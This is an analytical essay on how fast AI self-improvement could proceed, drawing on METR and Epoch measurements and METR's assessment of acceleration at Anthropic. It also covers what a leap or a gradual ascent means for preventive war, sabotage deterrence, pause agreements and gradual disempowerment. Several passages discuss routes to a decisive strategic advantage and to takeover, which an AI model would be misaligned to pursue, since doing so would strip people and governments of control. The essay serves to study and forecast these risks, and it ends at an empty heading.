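Outside software, experiments can be slow no matter how intelligent the experimenter is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make progress by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents were more likely to pick the most useful hypothesis available, but a test took the same time for every agent. An agent that always picked the most useful hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were fast, as they can be in software, and 902 when each test took 100 times as long, as in a laboratory.

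Luuk also calculated the maximum speedup from intelligence. In the simulation, an ordinary agent deliberately picked the best hypothesis 10% of the time and a superintelligent agent did so 90% of the time. Both chose at random otherwise. The superintelligent agent could be at most nine times as fast, even if nearly all hypotheses were useless.

This limit follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. Besides choosing from a list, real scientists invent faster tests, run many at once and find new answers in old data, and a superintelligence might do all of this much better. But the simulation shows why AI could improve quickly on computers long before it transformed medicine or manufacturing. Luuk agrees that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. Physical experiments would therefore slow the loop mainly when it depended on better chips or on knowledge of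 the physical world.

Self-improvement might also raise some abilities and not others. Wu distinguishes between AI getting better at AI research tests and getting better at economically valuable work in general. Ord similarly notes that training data contains little about skills that people rarely put into words. Even a successful loop might therefore produce a more extreme savant system before it produced superintelligence.

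### A rapid ascent or a leap?

The models suggest that self-improvement is more likely to produce a rapid ascent than a sudden leap. Ord describes a plausible course in which progress starts at the pace of human researchers and speeds up as AI takes over the research and shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a fast but steady rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. The change could still be enormous without any step being far larger than the ones before it.

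Self-improvement would look more like a leap if the rounds stayed the same length while the research within them sped up. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and AI doubles the speed of research after each release. The first release adds half a year of progress at the old human pace, and the next four add one, two, four and eight years. The fifth release is as large as the hypothetical 80-point leap described earlier. It would surprise anyone who had seen only the first two releases, but not someone who had followed them all and noticed that each advance was double the last.

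The loop could also cause a true leap indirectly. If AI still lacks an important insight that people would need 20 years to find, AI systems doing research ten times as fast might find it in two. The insight would cause the leap, as it could have if humans had found it, but many AI researchers would already be available to build on it.

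## Is AI progress gradual now, and would a leap be noticed in time?

On a chart of AI's abilities over time, a leap would appear as one model far above the trend line, and a rapid ascent as an upward bend in the line. The data up to late 2026 look much more like a bend. No model has been more than a few months of progress ahead of the trend, but the line has become steeper, and one company's models have probably been improving about twice as fast as they used to.

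### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR measures an AI's time horizon, the measure Tadepalli used to model AI research, by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then having the AI attempt them. The AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and its time horizon is how long people take on tasks where its success rate falls to 50%.

According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could do 14-hour tasks half the time, but its success rate reached 80% only for one-hour tasks. A 14-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can reliably replace a person for 14 hours.

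METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released since 2024, the post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly expanding their use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and couldn't keep doing so for long. There is little sign of a slowdown so far. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

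One reason is that METR is running out of hard tasks. Its longest task takes a person about 30 hours. From other test scores, Todd estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which followed Opus 4.6 by about two months, would have a horizon of around 40 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit. METR judged that the model's advance was roughly on trend and that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

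In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

This is a serious weakness in a warning system. If the longest task takes 30 hours, a model with a 400-hour horizon and one with a 4,000-hour horizon would both pass almost every task. The test would show that both models were beyond its range, but would barely distinguish between them.

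### One scale for many tests

The research group Epoch AI gets around part of this problem by putting the results of many benchmarks on a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch fits a statistical model to all the scores together to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how able each AI is. It can then add harder benchmarks as AIs master the old ones, without starting a new trend line.

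Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the scale. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), a gain of 44 points in 29 months, or about 18 points a year. In October, Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, just behind the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 therefore beat October's best score by less than eight points, or at most about five months of average progress. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but it is far short of a leap of several years.

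Differences of a point or two mean little. Epoch's figure for Claude Fable 5.1 moved from 164 to 166 between two of its posts. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that gives better-justified margins of error.

A single number also hides uneven abilities. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, below Fable 5.1's 167. If a system leapt ahead in only one field, the overall index would understate the change.

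### Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend?

Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models, was the strongest candidate for a break from gradual progress. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, probably with more programming and agent tasks. On that version, Todd found that the model represented about six months of progress in two. By AI Impacts' method, this is a jump of four months, far short of the ten years needed to count as substantial.

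Outside estimates on Epoch's scale put Mythos Preview roughly on trend. One reader of Todd's article pointed out that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's data for comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. If so, Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but not of the industry's trend. That fits Todd's suggestion that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up.

Todd also thought Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. A one-off increase like this brings forward some future progress, and later models then continue at the old rate from a higher starting point. If AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster, later models would keep pulling further ahead of the old trend. Todd thought catching up or a large training run was more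 likely, but one model wasn't enough to tell which explanation was right.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided more data. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw measurements from training and scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

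The twofold speedup that Patel cited compares Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team agreed on it, but the estimates vary with the evidence and method.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
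| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the third row comes from choices such as assumptions about task difficulty, and METR found that most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

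METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher reported trying far more ideas since AI took over the day or two of work needed to test each one, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

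Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

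The public evidence supports some acceleration, which could be anywhere from slight to nearly threefold. The case for "about twice" and for the 80% share depends heavily on trusting METR's judgment.

Even with scores for unreleased models, researchers also can't yet tell whether Anthropic's progress included a small jump as well as a change of pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards, but that the internal models rule this out. LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted quite well.

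### Superintelligence within a year?

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) begins with how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress.

Effective compute grows through more computing power and better software. If each used to contribute half of that growth, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

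Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so software progress rises with the square root of the amount of work. Doubling software progress then takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the rough estimate for tripling from nine times to ten. A tenfold gain means each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers.

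Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

The step from there to superintelligence depends on the acceleration compounding. Suppose AI research now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time AI advances by what used to be a year's progress. The next such advance takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the total never exceeds one year. If each doubling requires what used to be two years' progress, the same process takes two years. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, each year brings what used to be two years' progress. These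 numbers are invented, but the timing depends heavily on the strength of the feedback, which METR's twofold figure doesn't measure.

Cotra calls the one-year result a naive extrapolation. It holds only if METR is roughly right about both the speedup and AI's share of it, gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to the rest of research, and experiments and training runs stop limiting the pace. By Cotra's own reasoning, AI also has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at double the old rate, because ideas get harder to find. Ord argues that a few years of measurements can't show how the rest of the curve will look. The extrapolation is a good reason to take the possibility of superintelligence by late 2027 seriously, but not a good reason to expect it.

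### How forecasters differ

METR's result surprised some people who had studied the question closely. In April, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted reports that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Todd reports that Greenblatt estimated about 1.6 times, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

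The forecasters roughly agree on how researchers' productivity translates into overall progress. By Cotra's method, a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would make progress 1.13 to 1.18 times as fast, which is close to Todd's figure. They disagree mainly about how productive researchers have become. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats a true fourfold gain as a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. Cotra's estimate of the gain is now more than twice that.

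Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions, and if the new code was as good as the old, researchers' output must have more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed.

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research differ by more than a decade. In February, a simple model by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. In November, Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. By that projection, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. A short trend in one company's own figures is a weak basis for such a precise date.

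In the November 2026 debate that Patel reported, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's estimate is consistent with his median date of 2040 for full automation, because someone can expect bottlenecks to last many years and still think it quite possible that they won't. Even his lower estimate gives little reason to delay preparing, since a 20% chance within about two years is very high for an event of this size.

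### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has tried to define in advance what would count as a warning, but its first attempts had gaps. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, there are two conditions:

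- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. Brinsa describes a private version, read by METR, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 using one of the private indicators.

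METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thought it already had.

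The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's later estimate from Anthropic's index ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available measurement could have shown whether the company was above or below 2. The second condition is also vague. If AI causes 80% of a twofold speedup, then by a simple calculation AI alone accounts for 1.8 times the old pace, and someone has to decide whether that is enough to meet the condition.

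METR published its review 16 weeks after 15 July. At twice the old pace, AI would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months. The delay did no obvious harm, since METR judged the risk low, but it would be much more serious if progress were ten times as fast. Companies could reduce the problem by acting when an estimate approaches the threshold, without waiting for proof that they have crossed it.

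A leap would be easier to recognise than this gradual acceleration. If the tests were hard enough, a model eight years ahead of the trend would stand out in any analysis of the scores. But people could recognise the leap only once the model existed, whereas with the gradual acceleration they had months of ambiguous warning.

### What unreleased models hide

Who notices a leap first depends on who has access to the models. Anthropic's staff use some models that the public never gets. METR placed these models on its timeline by the date when most employees gained access. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included.

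Gradual progress inside a company can look like a leap from outside. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on an index. The company then stops releasing them, while its internal progress speeds up to 30 points a year through many small improvements. When it releases its latest model two years later, the public sees a gain of 60 points in a day. That gain would have taken four years at the old rate, so the model is two years ahead of the old trend, although nobody inside the company saw an unusually large step.

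If internal progress had stayed at 15 points a year, the model would be on the old trend, but users would still have to adapt to two years of improvements all at once.

Unreleased models aren't always far ahead of public ones. dprkay found that two of the unreleased models on METR's chart were within about 1.7 points of public models with the same dates. Anthropic's index rises by about 29 points a year, so that gap is roughly three weeks of progress. But people outside Anthropic know this only because the company let METR publish the scores. Wildeford also points out that AI companies run their systems with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users, so they can achieve much more even with the same model. A company could therefore pull far ahead in what it can do with AI without having a better model to reveal.

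## Which path is more dangerous for peace between states?

A government that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power from AI may decide to attack while it still can. Political scientists call this preventive war. In their theory, the danger depends on how large the shift in power is, how quickly it comes and how much a war would destroy.

### When a declining state fights

War destroys things, so two states should always be able to find a deal that leaves both better off than fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) illustrates this with two states that dispute a territory worth 1. Suppose one state would win a war with probability p, the winner would take the whole territory, and the fighting would destroy a fraction d of its value. War is then worth p(1 − d) to that state and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. These add up to 1 − d, which is less than the 1 they could divide in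 peace.

A shift in power can prevent the deal. A rising state would like to buy off its rival with generous concessions, but nobody can force it to keep its promises once it is stronger. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight now. Powell derives this condition for war:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and the declining state could each secure by fighting, B is the value of everything they have to divide, now and later, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with the present one. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is what the two states save by not fighting. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps once by Δ, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition reduces to:

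Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a fifth of the value, a jump of more than 25 percentage points leads to war.

The same total shift in power can be much less dangerous when it takes longer. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the territory's value, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 70% to 30% in equal yearly steps. Both states value each year 5% less than the year before. Fighting now is worth 56% of the territory (0.7 × 0.8) to the declining state. If it waits, it can at best hold the whole territory until the shift is complete. After that, the rising state could secure 56% by fighting, so the declining state keeps at most 44%.

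| Time the shift takes | Value of fighting now | Most the declining state can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 47% | War |
| 4 years | 56% | 54% | War |
| 5 years | 56% | 57% | Peace |
| 10 years | 56% | 66% | Peace |

Powell's condition applies to only one step at a time, so it would miss the danger in the four-year case, where each step is just 10 points but the steps add up. Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. In the example, if the states discounted the future by 1% a year instead of 5%, even a shift spread over twenty years would end in war. A gradual shift is therefore safest when governments give little weight to the distant future.

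Between nuclear powers, a full-scale war would destroy far more than a fifth of what is at stake. If it destroyed half, even a shift from certain defeat to certain victory would not satisfy the condition. A less damaging attack easily could. If a state could permanently stop a rival's AI project and lose only 2% of what was at stake, counting the risk of retaliation, an expected shift of just over two points would justify the attack. Real sabotage would probably only delay the project, which makes it less attractive than in this example. Still, the calculation suggests that nuclear powers are much more likely to sabotage each other's AI projects than to start a war deliberately, and the danger is then that the sabotage escalates.

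### How a leap and an ascent shift power

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. A sudden leap could provide one in a single step, which is the worst case in Powell's theory, but only if rivals see it coming. If they don't, they won't start a preventive war over it, and the danger would come afterwards, in the months when the leading state had the AI but had not yet turned it into weapons or defences. A rival that found out during those months would have a strong reason to act immediately.

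False alarms could be as dangerous as real leaps. Powell's model assumes that both states know the odds, but a government watching a foreign AI project would be guessing, and it might attack to prevent a leap that was never going to happen.

A leap could also increase the advantage of striking first, for example by helping one side find the other's nuclear submarines. Powell treats this as another kind of power shift, because a state that holds back gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If attacking first adds 15 points to a state's chance of winning and being attacked first takes away 15, a state that holds back and is attacked has a 30-point lower chance of winning than if it had struck first. That difference is enough to make patient states fight when war destroys a fifth of the value of what they are fighting over. An AI that could disarm a nuclear power would endanger peace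 both by increasing the advantage of striking first and by reducing the attacker's losses in war.

A gradual ascent leaves time for rivals to catch up, bargain and agree on inspections. But it also lengthens the race, and Powell describes a second way to war, in which the cost of staying armed makes war preferable. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. He wrote to his secretary of state that they might then have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. In Powell's model, if war would permanently destroy a fifth of two patient states' combined resources, at least one of them prefers war once arms take up more than a fifth of those resources every year. An AI race would have to become extremely expensive to reach that point, and Eisenhower did not start a war with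 the Soviet Union. A long race is dangerous mainly because it gives accidents and crises more time to happen.

A rapid ascent protects peace between states much less than a gradual one does, and in this respect it is closer to a leap. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a state that is six months ahead has about three times as much as its rival. If progress became ten times as fast, the same six-month lead would give it 100,000 times as much, and the rival would have to respond within weeks to a change that once took years.

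### Can one state pull decisively ahead without a leap?

AI Impacts says that a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) arguably requires a large discontinuity. Daniel Kokotajlo argued the opposite in 2019 and later corrected part of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others in technology could plausibly have conquered them. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 10 to 100, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length. A company or state that kept its discoveries secret for a few years could therefore gain a decisive advantage even if AI improved smoothly.

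No country managed this during the Industrial Revolution. Britain passed laws to keep its new machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs took the designs abroad. Kokotajlo replied that an AI project could keep secrets more easily, because it is much smaller than an economy and would need to keep them only for months or years.

The mistake Kokotajlo later found concerns how a lead changes when everyone speeds up. Suppose researchers worldwide discover 10 important ideas a year. A 30-year lead then amounts to 300 ideas, as does a three-year lead if the pace rises to 100 ideas a year. But a project that was three years ahead at the old pace has only 30 secret ideas, which amount to a lead of less than four months at the new pace. To gain a decisive advantage, it would have to find another 270 before its rivals did.

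Whether it could do so depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides 90% of the acceleration for both, the second car ends up far less than three seconds behind. The wind stands for public research, which helps every project.

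This correction greatly weakens the original argument, and Kokotajlo considers the argument's central reasoning wrong. But he still thinks that one company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Paul Christiano also accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo instead had in mind a company gaining control of its own government.

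Anthropic's recent acceleration seems to come mostly from its own AI, which is a reason to take the remaining argument seriously. The evidence is weaker for states than for companies, because a government would have to keep the work secret from foreign spies as well as competitors. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project, but it still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

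### Deterrence by sabotage

If states have good reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project, the threat alone might stop anyone from starting one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either side would destroy both.

Under MAIM, states spy on one another's AI projects. If one state makes a bid for dominance, its rivals can respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are relatively easy to attack. They recommend more transparency and inspections, so that states don't mistake ordinary AI work for a bid for dominance.

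Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence scheme proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, states must stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. They must therefore recognise the danger in time and be able to do lasting damage. Critics have challenged the paper on both points.

Gradual progress gives states no obvious point at which to act against a rival. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective, because its red lines are unclear, rivals can see little of one another's work, and it is hard to tell who carried out an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* accepts the basic picture of the rivalry but also finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence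 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than the deterrence proposal implies.

The critics have a point, since even METR, with private data from inside Anthropic, couldn't tell whether the company's progress had more than doubled in speed. A foreign intelligence agency would know far less. A state that treated every improvement as a threat would be attacking constantly, but one that waited for proof might act too late. But a gradual ascent also gives a state many chances to act, so if it misjudges the situation in March, it can still respond in June.

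Rivals might get only one chance to stop a sudden leap, and how much warning they get depends on what causes it. If the leap requires an enormous training run, they can see the data centre being built, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such runs could be relatively easy to sabotage. A new algorithm that runs on existing computers might give them no visible warning. Its inventors could also copy the finished system to many places, so bombing one data centre would not remove it. MIRI doubts more generally that sabotage can keep a determined state from making progress.

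MAIM also conflicts with the security that AI projects need for other reasons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a project must be secure enough to keep its models away from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if companies protected themselves so well that cyberattacks and other kinds of sabotage stopped working, rival states could be left with only missiles, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

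Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. They expect states to be inclined to sabotage their rivals in any case, and want to turn that impulse into stable deterrence. Powell's condition supports their claim about the motive for sabotage, since even a small expected shift in power can justify an attack if the attacker expects to lose little by it. But this motive does not guarantee stability, because two states can both be willing to attack and still disagree about whether a line has been crossed. That risk is greatest when progress is fast and neither state can see much of what the other is doing.

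### How long would an agreement to pause hold?

States could also agree to slow down and check that everyone complies. Plan A, from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, is a detailed recent proposal. Under it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the aim is to replace the race with about a decade of slower, transparent development, which would give people time to work on alignment and share the benefits of AI.

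Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long such a pause could last if both countries kept buying chips. In the model, one country is six months behind the other. The follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to copy as it gets closer. If only the leader paused, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up instead of six.

During a joint pause, the gap in ability stays the same, but computing power doubles every six months. A country that started a secret programme late in the pause would therefore have far more chips than one that started early. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The other country would have to discover the programme and respond within that time.

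Gan then asks whether both countries would want to comply. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each of them, an open race is worth 1.0, and cheating is worth 3.2 if the other side doesn't respond. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the race resumes. Cheating is therefore worth less than cooperating if the chance of catching it in time is at least 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The less time inspectors have, the more intensively they have to search to keep the chance that high. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would give up more than 1.5 for monitoring.

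| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Gain from cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain disappears after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. By then, a secret programme would not have time to catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is never worth joining. A two-month delay between discovering a secret programme and restarting shortens the agreement to 10.9 months.

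These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, including the 2.5, 1.0 and 3.2. They assume that a leading country that pauses loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the level at which it paused, even though the original leader would still finish first in the model if it resumed on schedule. The cost of monitoring leaves out the risk that inspections could reveal secrets, which may be the main reason a government would refuse inspections.

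In another, more worrying version of the calculation, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Here Gan uses the takeoff model's own estimate that an immediate race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At first, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes less deadly and the threat becomes believable, but monitoring gets too expensive soon afterwards.

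The general mechanism is more convincing than any of the dates. Looking only at what each side's best AI can do would give false reassurance, because the ability to cheat grows with the stock of chips. Plan A's five-year pause would need either much cheaper monitoring than Gan's main example assumes or a limit on new chips as well as on research. A limit on chips would help because, in the model, the time needed to catch up stops shrinking if computing power stops growing.

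*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how safeguards built into AI chips could help states reassure one another. For example, a state could guarantee that its AI work will not undermine any other state's nuclear deterrent, even if the overall balance of power changes. By Powell's reasoning, this could be especially valuable because war would remain so destructive that even a large shift in power would not make it worthwhile.

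Agreements are hardest to keep between near equals. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheating country ahead, and how long the agreement can last depends on how large a lead would be decisive. It can last 12.4 months if a decisive lead takes 12 months of secret work at full speed, but it can't start if six months would be enough.

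The prospect of a leap would make this much worse, because a few weeks of secret work might bring a decisive lead. Inspectors can count chips and audit data centres, but they would be unlikely to find a new algorithm that a small team was testing on ordinary computers.

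## Which path is more dangerous for politics within a country?

Presidents and dictators need people to work, pay taxes, carry out orders and serve in the army, which gives ordinary people some power even where they can't vote. A sudden leap in AI that gave one small group a decisive lead might quickly free that group from this need. Gradual progress could weaken the need over many years without anyone planning to take power. The worst case may be a sudden leap in a country that has already handed much of its army and administration to AI.

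### Losing influence without a coup

Elections are the most visible reason governments serve their citizens, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments' dependence on people may matter even more. A ruler who wants a productive economy has to educate the workforce, and one who wants a motivated army has to treat the population it comes from reasonably well. Even tax collection works mainly because most people comply voluntarily. If AI can do the work, the fighting and the administration, governments have less reason to serve their citizens.

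The economic argument starts with wages. For over a century, about 60% of American national output has gone to workers. They spend most of what they earn, so companies produce what people want, and governments tax the proceeds. If AI replaces much of their labour, most income will no longer go to workers.

The invented figures below show how this could reduce people's influence while making them richer. National income grows fivefold, but the share that goes to wages falls from 60% to 20%. The government taxes wages at 30% and all other income at 20%.

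| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 500 |
| Wages | 60 | 100 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 30 |
| Tax from other income | 8 | 80 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 27% |

Workers earn two-thirds more than before, but the government now gets most of its money from other sources and loses less by neglecting them. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

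Governments also need people to use force on their behalf. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the groups they come from risks a mutiny. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. They might also let a government break up protests before the protests had any effect.

Laws also depend on officials and judges, who can use discretion in applying them. If AI drafts, interprets and applies the law, the law could become too complicated for citizens to challenge without AI of their own. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing ones meant.

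All of this could happen even if no AI wants power, because companies that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to companies that don't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their economic position. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

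Their main precedent is the "rentier state", which is funded largely by income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to its citizens. The comparison is useful but doesn't prove that democracy would fail, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But the Norwegian government still needs its citizens' work, taxes and military service, so its example tests only part of the argument.

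### Would people let it happen?

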